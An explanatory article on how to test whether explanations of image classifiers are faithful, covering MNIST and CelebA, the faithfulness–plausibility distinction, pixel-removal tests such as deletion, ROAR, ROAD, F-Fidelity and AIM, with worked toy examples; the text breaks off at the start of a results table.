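# Testing whether explanations of image classifiers are faithful: MNIST, CelebA and the missing ground truth

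## What it means for an explanation of an image classifier to be faithful

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digit 7 or "smiling". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored values (the weights), adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network returns the right class for most of a large set of labelled pictures. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

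The rule an image classifier uses to tell a 7 from a 9 exists only as the network's thousands or millions of weights. An explanation describes what the network relied on, in a form short enough for a person to understand, and it is faithful to the extent that the description is correct.

Three forms of explanation recur in tests on images.

- An attribution map, also known as a saliency map or heatmap, gives every pixel a number for its importance to one prediction. Software usually shows it as a coloured layer over the picture. One way to compute it is to measure how fast the winning score changes as each pixel's value changes (the gradient).
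- A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the picture that the classifier puts in another class. The viewer compares the two pictures to see what would change the decision.
- A concept explanation uses named properties instead of pixels. For a classifier of smiles it might give an open mouth as the main reason and blond hair as a minor one.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations. It adds two more types of explanation: simple models that imitate the classifier, and justifications written in ordinary language.

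### MNIST and CelebA

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with a label from 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database* provides 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges took the digits from two collections of the US standards institute NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in the larger frame. A pixel value of 0 means background and 255 means full ink.

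Testers use MNIST largely for practical reasons. LeCun and colleagues recommend it to people who want to try methods on real data with little preparation, and their table of past results lists an error rate of 0.95 per cent for LeNet-5, a small early network. The digits are easy to recognise, and the blank background suggests an obvious value to replace a removed pixel. This simplicity is also a weakness, because the images contain no scenery or lighting for a network to pick up by mistake. The first 5,000 test images are also cleaner and easier than the rest, which matters to testers who explain only the first few hundred.

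CelebA is closer to ordinary photography, with varied poses and cluttered backgrounds. MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, contains 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, all taken from the internet. Each picture has yes/no labels for 40 attributes, for a total of more than eight million labels. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) described this as 20 times the size of the largest public dataset of the time.

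CelebA is used for these tests because its pictures are labelled with 40 attributes. A tester can train a network to predict one attribute and check whether it relies on any of the other 39, and the labels supply ready-made concepts for concept explanations. *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020), a study of image search, chose CelebA for its binary attributes, its size and its wide acceptance. It also counts 115,114 different combinations of attributes in the data. Forty yes/no attributes allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, so changing a single attribute of a face can easily produce a combination that no training picture had. Some attributes, such as "big nose", also have no sharp boundary.

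### Faithfulness and the properties people confuse with it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and later authors repeat the distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language software, but the distinction doesn't depend on language. An explanation can have either one without the other, and they regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with its explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the program actually produced the forecast.

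Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because they would have to understand the model already, in which case they would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was random.

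Faithfulness is also separate from the accuracy of the classifier. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, who warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for solving the task. If a network classifies a 9 as a 7 because the loop is faint, a faithful explanation points to the faint loop. If a network detects smiles from the colour of the backdrop, a faithful explanation points to the backdrop. Dembinsky and colleagues use heatmaps for a picture of a bird to illustrate how hard it is to judge an explanation by its appearance. When a heatmap looks odd, the network may be relying on something odd, or the network may be fine and the heatmap wrong. A sensible heatmap can also mislead, since a poor explanation can highlight the bird even when the network is flawed.

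Stability under small changes of the input is harder to separate from faithfulness. Many researchers test whether an explanation stays the same when the picture changes slightly and the prediction does not. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This assumption can fail, because a network may reach the same class by different routes on two nearly identical pictures. A faithful explanation would then have to change between them. A program that returned the same heatmap for every picture would also be perfectly stable without describing how the model reasons. Dembinsky and colleagues accordingly list stability, which they call "continuity", apart from faithfulness, which they call "fidelity". Other authors use "fidelity" for something weaker, whether the explanation reproduces the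 model's predictions.

### A definition relative to interventions

Defining a faithful explanation as one that "reflects the process behind the prediction" is too vague to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, gives a more exact definition. It was written for models that produce text, but it carries over to images if pixels replace words. An explanation is faithful with respect to a chosen family of interventions (ways of altering the input or the inside of the network) and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions.

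- **Agreement.** The explanation predicts what each intervention does to the score. Write Δ for the change observed when the altered input goes through the network, and Δ̂ for the change computed from the explanation's importance values alone, without running the network again. Agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- **Validity.** The altered inputs are of a kind that the network met in training, or that its training explicitly prepared it for.

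The tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg had called for six years earlier. They expected every method to fail somewhere if it had to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information.

Which of two explanations is more faithful can depend on the family of interventions used to test them. Suppose a network's score for "seven" is 10 if an image contains at least one of two strokes, A and B, and 0 if it contains neither. For an image with both strokes, one attribution map gives each stroke an importance of 5, and another gives each an importance of 0. A reader predicts the effect of removing strokes by adding up their importance. The first map correctly predicts a drop of 10 when both strokes are removed, and the second correctly predicts no change when only one is removed.

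| Intervention | Observed drop in score | Predicted by the map with 5 and 5 | Predicted by the map with 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Remove B | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Remove A and B | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 1, a tester who removes one stroke at a time will pass the map of zeros and fail the other map. A tester who removes both strokes at once will do the opposite. Both measure the network correctly, but they test different interventions. No pair of importance values fits all three rows unless the tolerance rises to about 3.3.

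A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, but people usually want to know what would happen if the pixel's content were removed. Madsen and colleagues count this mismatch as a failure of agreement. The result of a test also depends on the value that replaces a removed pixel. On MNIST, replacing pixels with 0 erases ink but leaves blank areas unchanged, so it cannot show that a network relies on the gap at the left of a 7, where a 9 would have the side of its loop. Replacing the same pixels with grey could show it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method depends on choices of this kind, and that a heatmap means little until its makers report them.

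The validity condition is more open to dispute. Ordinary image classifiers are not trained on pictures with patches cut out, so on a strict reading no attribution map of an ordinary classifier could be faithful with respect to cutting out patches. Guide Labs trains its models on text with words masked out, and its definition favours models built that way. The condition guards against treating a network's response to a picture with missing patches as evidence of what the network relies on in whole pictures. One can accept that concern without making it part of the meaning of "faithful", since the response is still a fact about the network.

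### What is missing when the weights are known

Researchers often say that tests of explanations lack ground truth, meaning that nobody has an independent and correct description, in terms a person can use, of which features of a picture the network responds to. The phrase can mislead, because the network's weights and outputs are all available. The owner of an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 300 units can print all 238,510 weights, including the constants added in each layer, and can run any picture through the network and read off the ten scores.

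A linear classifier computes each class score as a constant plus the sum, over all pixels, of weight times pixel value, so its weights already describe the computation. Setting a pixel to 0 therefore changes the score by exactly that pixel's weight times its value, and a map of these products meets the agreement condition with zero tolerance for any set of removed pixels. However, LeCun and colleagues list a linear classifier with a 12 per cent error rate on MNIST, more than twelve times that of LeNet-5. In the more accurate networks, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so no list of 784 numbers can give the effect of every intervention. Testing every possible image is not feasible either, because the number of different 28 by 28 grey images has 1,889 digits.

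Looking inside the network is of limited help. A common technique is to train a small extra classifier, called a probe, to detect some piece of information in the network's internal values. For example, a probe trained on a smile detector's internal values might recover whether the person wears glasses. Madsen and colleagues point out that even if a probe is perfectly accurate, the network may not use that information at all.

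### The labels, the learned rule and the marked region

A faithful explanation of an image classifier describes the rule that the network learned. For the CelebA attribute "smiling", that rule could involve the mouth, the cheeks, the eyes or something that merely tends to accompany smiles in photographs of celebrities. It can be confused with the rule behind the labels, which is roughly what an annotator counted as a smile, or with the region that a person would outline if asked where the smile is.

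Good test accuracy means that the learned rule agrees with the labels on most pictures of the kind tested, but many different rules can achieve that. Madsen and colleagues cite findings that two models of indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradictory attributions for the same input, so we cannot use the labels to determine which explanation is right for which model.

The marked region causes the most trouble in practice because it is so easy to score against. A person draws a mask around the object, and the tester measures how well the attribution map matches it. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest pixel lies inside the mask. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total importance that falls inside the mask. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) notes that both measure agreement with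 an annotation, not whether the model's output depends on the region. Its example is a set of brain scans in which earlier work had predicted the type of tumour from information outside the tumour. If a network relies on that information, a map that highlights the tumour would score well against a doctor's outline despite being wrong about the network, and a faithful map would score badly.

The network's only role in the calculation is to supply the map. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) observes that a method that favoured the foreground object, whatever the model did, would score higher. Masks can also be wrong when the network does look at the right object. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) concedes this problem in its own evaluation, which assumes that an ideal map covers the whole object, although a classifier may need only the face and ignore the rest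 of the body.

Overlap with a mask drawn by a person measures plausibility, the match between an explanation and human expectation. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the tester has separate grounds for thinking that the network relies on the marked region, for instance because they built that rule into the training data. Some papers still treat overlap as a measure of faithfulness. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game among the measures of fidelity, alongside tests that alter the image. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports overlap with masks as "locality faithfulness" and weights it by the classifier's accuracy, which brings in the labels as well. Where it has no masks, it hides parts of the image and records the class probability, which does test the network.

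### Three ways to turn a 9 into a 7

Counterfactual explanations can be unfaithful even though they need no mask and the classifier itself confirms the result. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show why in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network on MNIST to more than 90 per cent accuracy, picked a 9 that it classified correctly, and used three existing methods to turn it into a 7.

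The method called Wachter, after its first author, searches pixel values directly. It minimises a loss that falls as the network's output approaches "seven", plus a penalty for distance from the original image. The result is almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Schut repeatedly changes the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, with no distance penalty, to find an image that the network classifies with high confidence. Its result looks like a 9 with stray marks of the kind used to fool classifiers. REVISE uses a second network, trained to generate digits, and searches only among the images that this generator can produce. Its result looks much more like a real 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

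The REVISE picture is the most plausible explanation, and most people would choose it as the best. It suggests that the classifier uses the closed loop to tell a 9 from a 7. But the generator was trained to draw convincing digits, so it would have drawn an open 7 whether or not the classifier uses the loop. The Wachter picture is evidence against the suggestion, because it still looks like a 9, closed loop included, and the classifier labels it a 7. Opening the loop is therefore not necessary to change the label, though it might be sufficient. A tester could check by opening the loop in other 9s without changing anything else, or by closing it again in the REVISE picture and leaving the other changes in place.

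Each picture shows that the classifier assigns that particular image to "seven". The three differ in what a viewer will infer about other images, and the change of label does not test those inferences. Each method searches for a picture with the new label, so a change of label shows only that the search succeeded. Searches sometimes fail. In another example from the same paper, meant to turn a 3 into a 5, the classifier did not classify the Schut picture as a 5.

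Altmeyer and colleagues propose a different criterion. They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of 7s, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution of 7s that the classifier has learned. To sample from the learned distribution, they start from random noise and change it step by step, with some added randomness, towards pictures with a high score for "seven". Unfaithfulness is the average distance between the counterfactual and these samples. Over many MNIST counterfactuals for the same type of network, Wachter, Schut and REVISE scored almost the same, at 0.247, 0.247 and 0.248. The paper's own method, ECCCo, had the lowest unfaithfulness, at 0.243, but it was also the least plausible of the methods compared, with an implausibility of 0.420, compared with 0.301 for REVISE.

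These numbers should be read with caution, because ECCCo had an advantage from the start. It searches for pictures that score high for the target class, and the samples it is compared with come from a search for the same thing. The criterion also concerns what the classifier treats as a typical 7, not why it classified this picture as a 9. The ECCCo paper acknowledges that the result depends on the choice of distance.

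Their central observation, that a faithful counterfactual will look odd if the classifier has learned an odd representation of a 7, does not depend on the measure. The remedy is to change the classifier. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) attempts this by using counterfactuals from ECCCo during training. The counterfactuals for the retrained MNIST network look like recognisable digits, but implausibility fell by only about 6 per cent on one measure and did not improve on another.

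### When a test is informative

An unfaithful explanation can easily pass the change-of-label test. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, linked such cases to a wider habit among researchers of producing attractive pictures without first stating which outcome would count against their account of the model. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test requires more. *Confirming the Null* (2024) explains that a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the experiment would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) applies the idea to neural networks and recommends trying a method on systems of known design to see whether it can expose a false account of how they work.

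A tester can sometimes quantify this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes computing the same explanation for a set of networks with, for example, randomised weights, and counting how many score at least as well as the real one. If none of 20 does, the chance that random computation alone would score so well is at most 1 in 21, about 5 per cent. A low figure rules out explanations that would fit any random network equally well, but not an explanation that depends on the trained network and still misdescribes it, as the REVISE picture may do. A test is informative if an unfaithful explanation would probably fail it, and the tester has to say which unfaithful explanations would probably fail.

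## Removing pixels and measuring the change in the prediction

In the most common test of an attribution map, the tester removes the pixels the map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. If the map is faithful, the score should fall further than it would after removing the same number of pixels at random. The test doesn't require a hand-drawn mask, and how sensible the map looks doesn't affect the result.

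### The standard procedure

A network for MNIST needs 784 numbers as input, so a tester "removes" a pixel by overwriting it with a baseline value, such as black, the mean colour or a blur of the surrounding pixels. The basic test, called deletion, has five steps.

1. Run the picture through the network and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Compute the attribution map and rank the pixels from most to least important.
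3. Overwrite the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 5 per cent.
4. Run the altered picture through the network, record the new probability, and continue down the ranking.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

Suppose the probability of "seven" starts at 0.98 and a tester removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one map the probability falls to 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. With another it falls to 0.90, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas under the curves of 0.30 and 0.61. The first map does better because removing its top quarter takes away most of the probability.

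In the insertion test, the tester starts from a blank or blurred picture and puts the original pixels back, most important first. If the explanation is faithful, the probability should rise quickly, so a large area under the probability curve is good.

Many papers name the same tests by the order of removal. "Most relevant first" (MoRF) is deletion. "Least relevant first" (LeRF) removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, and the score should stay high for as long as possible. If the baseline is the same, LeRF and insertion produce the same pictures in reverse order. For example, putting the top 100 pixels of an MNIST digit onto a blank frame gives the same picture as removing the other 684. Both measure whether the top pixels are enough for the prediction, while deletion measures whether the network can make the prediction without them.

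Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, combine the two orders into one number, the area between the curves. They use the accuracy over many pictures instead of the probability for one:

ABC = average over K steps of [Acc(LeRF, step k) − Acc(MoRF, step k)] / [Acc(original) − Acc(everything replaced)]

A random ranking should score about 0, because it removes equally arbitrary pixels in both orders.

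### Sensitivity-n and infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only how the pixels rank by importance. A map that gives two pixels importances of 0.9 and 0.1 produces the same curve as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Sensitivity-n (Ancona et al., 2017) and infidelity (Yeh et al., 2019) also test the sizes of the importance values.

Write f(x) for the class score of picture x, Rᵢ for the importance of pixel i, and S for a set of n pixels. Let R(S) be the sum of the importances in S, and let x∖S be the picture with those pixels overwritten. A map satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n pixels,

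R(S) = f(x) − f(x∖S)

Maps of real networks rarely satisfy this exactly. Testers therefore draw many random sets of size n and calculate the correlation between R(S) and the observed drop, then repeat for other values of n. The best possible correlation is 1. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every importance value leaves the result unchanged.

Infidelity is an average squared error:

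INFD = E[ ( Σ IᵢRᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is the amount subtracted from each pixel, drawn at random from a distribution that the tester chooses, and E is the average over these draws. To remove a set of pixels, the tester sets Iᵢ to the difference between pixel i and its baseline value if the pixel is in the set, and to 0 otherwise. Rᵢ is then the importance of pixel i per unit of change. The best possible infidelity is 0. Infidelity measures the same thing as the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, but averages the error over all interventions instead of setting a limit for each.

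### A two-pixel example

Two pixels are enough to reproduce the earlier example of the interchangeable strokes. If the score is f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), the picture is x = (1, 1) and the baseline is 0, removing one pixel leaves the score unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 1.

| Removed | Observed drop | Predicted by (0, 0) | Predicted by (1/2, 1/2) | Predicted by (1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
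| Pixel 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Pixel 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **Infidelity** | | **1/3** | **1/6** | **1/9** |

For importances (a, b), infidelity over the three removals is [a² + b² + (a + b − 1)²] / 3. Setting both derivatives to zero gives a = b = 1/3, so this map has the lowest possible infidelity on this test.

As with the strokes, the map of zeros is perfect if the tester always removes one pixel at a time. If the tester always removes both, every map whose values add up to 1 is perfect, including (1, 0), which gives all the importance to one of two interchangeable pixels. If the tester removes both pixels in a share w of the trials and a single random pixel in the rest, the best importance for each pixel is 2w / (1 + 3w), which rises from 0 to 1/2 as w goes from 0 to 1.

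The other measures do not identify a correct map. Sensitivity-1 requires both importances to be 0 and sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1, so no map can satisfy both. In the deletion test, the score is 1, then 1, then 0, whichever pixel is removed first, so every map gets the same area.

This function is fully known, so no ground truth is missing. The "right" importances still depend on w, which the tester chooses. The choice of removals therefore partly defines which answer a test counts as correct.

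### Why black is a special baseline on MNIST

The choice of baseline affects the answer in a similar way. Replacing pixels with black cannot reveal that a network relies on the gap at the left of a 7, because the gap is already black. Suppose a toy network's score for "seven" is the ink in the top bar minus the ink at the left, where ink runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (full). A clean 7 has a full bar and a blank left side, so its score is 1.

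| Baseline | Drop after removing the bar | Drop after removing the left side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black, the MNIST background) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (full ink) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 (grey) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network gives the bar and the gap equal weights with opposite signs, but replacing pixels with black reveals only the bar's effect, and replacing them with full ink reveals only the gap's. Replacing them with grey reveals both effects at half strength, but leaves grey patches unlike any in MNIST.

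Roughly four fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are already 0, so replacing them with black changes nothing. A map that ranks the gap in a 7 first will have a deletion curve that starts flat and will score poorly, even if the network depends on the gap. Ranking pixels by brightness ignores the network and just copies the digit, but it would probably score well because it removes all the ink in about the first fifth of the ranking. Tests that use a black baseline on MNIST should include this brightness ranking as a control, because a real map has to beat it to show anything about the network.

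One advantage of using black on MNIST is that it is a normal pixel value. Hsieh and colleagues warn that overwriting with zeros does the most damage where zero is not a natural value. Erasing the left side of an 8 in black leaves something close to a 3, a digit the network was trained on.

CelebA has no neutral colour to put in place of removed pixels. A black bar across the eyes may look like sunglasses, and a blurred patch makes a sharp photograph partly blurry. Eyeglasses and blurriness are both among the 40 labelled attributes, so a tester trying to remove information may be adding an attribute.

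### When the altered picture is too strange

The score can fall after a removal because the network relied on the removed pixels. It can also fall because of distribution shift, where the altered picture is so unlike the training pictures that the network no longer responds sensibly to anything in it. The deletion curve looks the same in both cases. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that sensitivity-n and insertion have the same problem.

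In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers. The network classified 76.68 per cent of the intact test photographs correctly. When they replaced 90 per cent of the pixels, chosen at random, with the mean colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on pictures with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53 per cent.

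The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it. Its failure does not show that it had relied on the particular pixels removed, which were chosen at random.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve this with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which trains a new network on the altered pictures. The tester computes an attribution map for every training and test picture and replaces the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 30 per cent, with the mean colour. The tester then trains a network with the same architecture from random weights on the altered training pictures. Because this network was trained on pictures with missing pixels, low accuracy on the altered test pictures should mean that the maps found the informative pixels. The tester repeats the training five times for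 each attribution method and level of removal.

Hooker and colleagues compared each method with a random ranking and an edge-detection filter, neither of which depends on the network. Plain gradients and two other popular methods, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, did no better than the random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat it. Both compute a map for each of 15 noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

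A limitation of ROAR, which its inventors acknowledge, is that it measures the accuracy of a different network from the one that produced the map. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR measures which features are important in the dataset more than which are important to one particular model. In the two-pixel example, if both pixels always have the same value, a network may use only the first. A faithful map marks the first as important, but after that pixel is removed, a new network learns to use the second and accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues answer that testing many levels of removal should reveal such redundancy, because accuracy would drop suddenly once the last copy is removed.

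Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data illustrates the difficulty. Each example had 16 features. All 16 contained noise from a shared source, but only the first four also contained the signal that determined the label. Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the 12 pure-noise features first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly as they removed these features, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 noise features, 75 per cent of the total, and began removing the informative ones. They count this as a success for ROAR.

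But the original model does use the noise features. Since the same noise runs through all 16 features, a least-squares fit uses the 12 to estimate the noise and subtracts it from the other four. Removing the 12 without retraining disrupts this subtraction, so the quick fall in accuracy correctly shows that the original model uses them. Retraining hides this, because the new model learns to cancel the noise using the four remaining features alone. ROAR therefore measures whether features are informative about the label, but a faithful explanation has to describe which features the model uses.

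#### Blurring a map improves its score

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found another fault in ROAR by blurring finished attribution maps and running the test again. The blurring used only the map, not the network or the picture, so it could not add any information about the network. Yet it lowered the retrained accuracy, which ROAR counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. This count reflects only the direction of each difference, and some differences were small.

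A two-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose each pixel is 0 or 1 at random and the label is the value of pixel 1. The maps mark pixel 1 as important for half of the networks and pixel 2 for the other half. When a map marks pixel 2, removing it leaves pixel 1, from which the retrained network can learn the label. Suppose we then replace all the maps with a fixed one that always marks pixel 1 and so contains no information about any of the networks. Removing pixel 1 leaves only pixel 2, so no retrained network can do better than guessing, and the ROAR score improves.

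A blurred map may really be better, since smoothing a noisy measurement can bring it closer to the truth without adding information, and a network probably relies on neighbouring pixels to a similar degree. But this cannot explain why results also differ between random maps. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each picture, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained accuracy was 71 per cent with scattered pixels removed and 28 per cent with the rectangle removed, though neither choice contains any information about the network. A retrained network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not the inside of a large hole.

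This gives methods with smooth maps an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already raised this possibility in 2021, when two methods with smooth maps scored slightly better than its own method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. After smoothing, its maps performed about as well as those of the other two methods.

### Filling the holes by interpolation

Retraining also gives the new network a cue that the old one never had. As *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes, it can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, proposed to make those positions hard to detect. Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), estimates each removed pixel from its eight neighbours:

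pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours) + a little random noise

The weights add up to 1. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, each has its own equation, and a computer solves them together. The noise prevents a network from recognising filled pixels by their exact fit to the formula.

The published version, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight attribution methods. With a fixed replacement colour and retraining, the MoRF and LeRF rankings of the methods were uncorrelated (−0.01). With noisy interpolation, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also changed the rankings much less with noisy interpolation. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 under MoRF and 0.94 under LeRF, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the fixed colour. ROAD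 therefore omits retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

ROAD avoids the main objection to ROAR because it tests the original network instead of a retrained one. Its weakness is that interpolation may restore what the tester meant to remove. If a map selects a few scattered pixels inside a thick MNIST stroke, their neighbours are all ink, so the formula fills the holes with ink and the digit is almost unchanged. If a map selects the entire stroke, the nearest remaining pixels are background, so the formula fills the stroke with background.

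This is probably why ROAD, like ROAR, gives better scores to blurry maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Better agreement between removal orders does not rule out such a bias, since both orders may share it.

### Fine-tuning with random masks

A network can also get used to missing pixels before the tester looks at any explanation. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, start from two simple measures:

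- Fid⁺ is the accuracy on intact pictures minus the accuracy after removing the explanation's pixels. It should be high.
- Fid⁻ is the accuracy on intact pictures minus the accuracy when only the explanation's pixels remain. It should be low.

In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the plain measures sometimes scored a random explanation higher than one that agreed with the known answer. They attribute this to distribution shift, and F-Fidelity changes the procedure in two ways. First, the tester fine-tunes the network (trains it further) on pictures with random pixels removed, up to a share β of each picture. Because the masks are random, they contain no information about the class or any explanation, and the same fine-tuned network can be used for all the methods being compared.

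Second, the tester removes only a random part of the explanation and never exceeds the limit used in the fine-tuning. For a picture of N pixels and an explanation of s pixels, the share removed is

α⁺ = min(α, βN / s)

where α is the share the tester would otherwise remove. Take an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, an explanation of 200 pixels, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The tester would like to remove 100 pixels, but the limit is 78. The tester averages the result over many random selections.

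To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the output of an existing explanation method. This gave them a series of methods whose correct order they claimed to know. F-Fidelity recovered that order better than the earlier measures did on images, time series and text.

The check assumes that adding noise makes an explanation less faithful, which is true only if the explanation was reasonably faithful to begin with. A map that outlines the foreground object regardless of what the network does will also look worse when noise is added. The experiment therefore shows that F-Fidelity can detect noise, but not that it can detect a clean map that is systematically wrong.

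Removing only part of an explanation can also make redundant pixels look unimportant. In the two-pixel example, suppose the explanation consists of both pixels and α is 0.5. The tester then always removes exactly one of them, the score never changes, and the explanation appears worthless even though the network depends only on these two pixels. A higher α would solve this, but it requires a higher β and fine-tuning that changes the network more. The fine-tuned network already differs slightly from the one the explanation describes.

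### Keeping the top pixels instead of removing them

Well-founded methods perform poorly under ROAR, which led Cai, Ardoin and colleagues to re-examine retraining itself in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). They trace much of the problem to negative importance values and call this the Sign issue.

Many attribution methods give a pixel a negative value if it lowers the probability of the predicted class. ROAR removes pixels from the highest value downwards, so it removes the strongly negative ones last. These pixels often show part of the object. Suppose a stroke raises the network's raw score for "nine" by 1 and its raw score for "seven" by 2. If both scores were 0 before and no other class matters, the softmax probability of "nine" falls from 0.50 to 0.27. The stroke gets a negative value for "nine" although it is evidence for a 9. After ROAR removes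 the pixels with higher values, a retrained network can still use the stroke to recognise 9s, so accuracy stays high and the explanation scores poorly.

One remedy is to rank pixels by the size of their values and ignore the sign. Integrated gradients had looked poor under ordinary ROAR, but in an example using this ranking with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, retrained accuracy fell to 6 per cent below that of random removal. Cai and colleagues prefer another remedy, keep-and-retrain, in which the tester keeps the top-ranked pixels, removes the rest and expects the retrained network to do well. An explanation then only has to find some useful pixels rather than every informative one.

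They also offer a faster version, in which the tester freezes every layer of the original network except the last and fine-tunes that layer on pictures reduced to their top pixels. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this was about 100 times faster than full retraining. The fine-tuned network also stays closer to the original than a fully retrained one, because the frozen layers still process pictures as before.

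The remaining fault is that whether pixels count as "useful" again depends partly on the data. A set of pixels can be enough to classify a picture even if the original network did not use them, especially with full retraining, and the positions of the kept pixels can themselves reveal the class. Freezing the layers reduces the first problem but does not remove it, because the refitted last layer may use internal values that the original one did not.

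Cai and colleagues also object to changing the replacement value, which ROAD does. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a reference picture to the actual one, so its values describe the difference from that reference. A test that uses another reference measures the difference from that one instead. Hooker and colleagues introduced the same mismatch by computing integrated gradients with a black reference picture but replacing the removed pixels with the mean colour. This may partly explain the method's poor result.

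### Replacing pixels with adversarial values

In May 2026 Hsieh and colleagues proposed AIM (Adversarial Information Masking), which "removes" a pixel by replacing its value with the one from an adversarial copy of the picture, rather than with a fixed colour or an interpolated value. An adversarial copy has limited changes designed to make the network fail. To make one, an algorithm adds some random noise to the picture and then takes ten steps. In each step it moves every pixel in the direction that increases the network's error, then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than a set distance from its original value. The tester chooses that distance so that a complete adversarial copy reduces accuracy to about chance.

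Hsieh and colleagues compared AIM with interpolation and with overwriting pixels with zero on ImageNet, pet photographs and brain scans. The table gives averages for a random ranking and for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's later layers. "Drop under MoRF" is the fall in accuracy as a share of the fall after replacing everything, averaged over the removal steps.

| Replacement | Random ranking: area between curves | Random ranking: drop under MoRF | Grad-CAM: drop under MoRF |
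|---|---|---|---|
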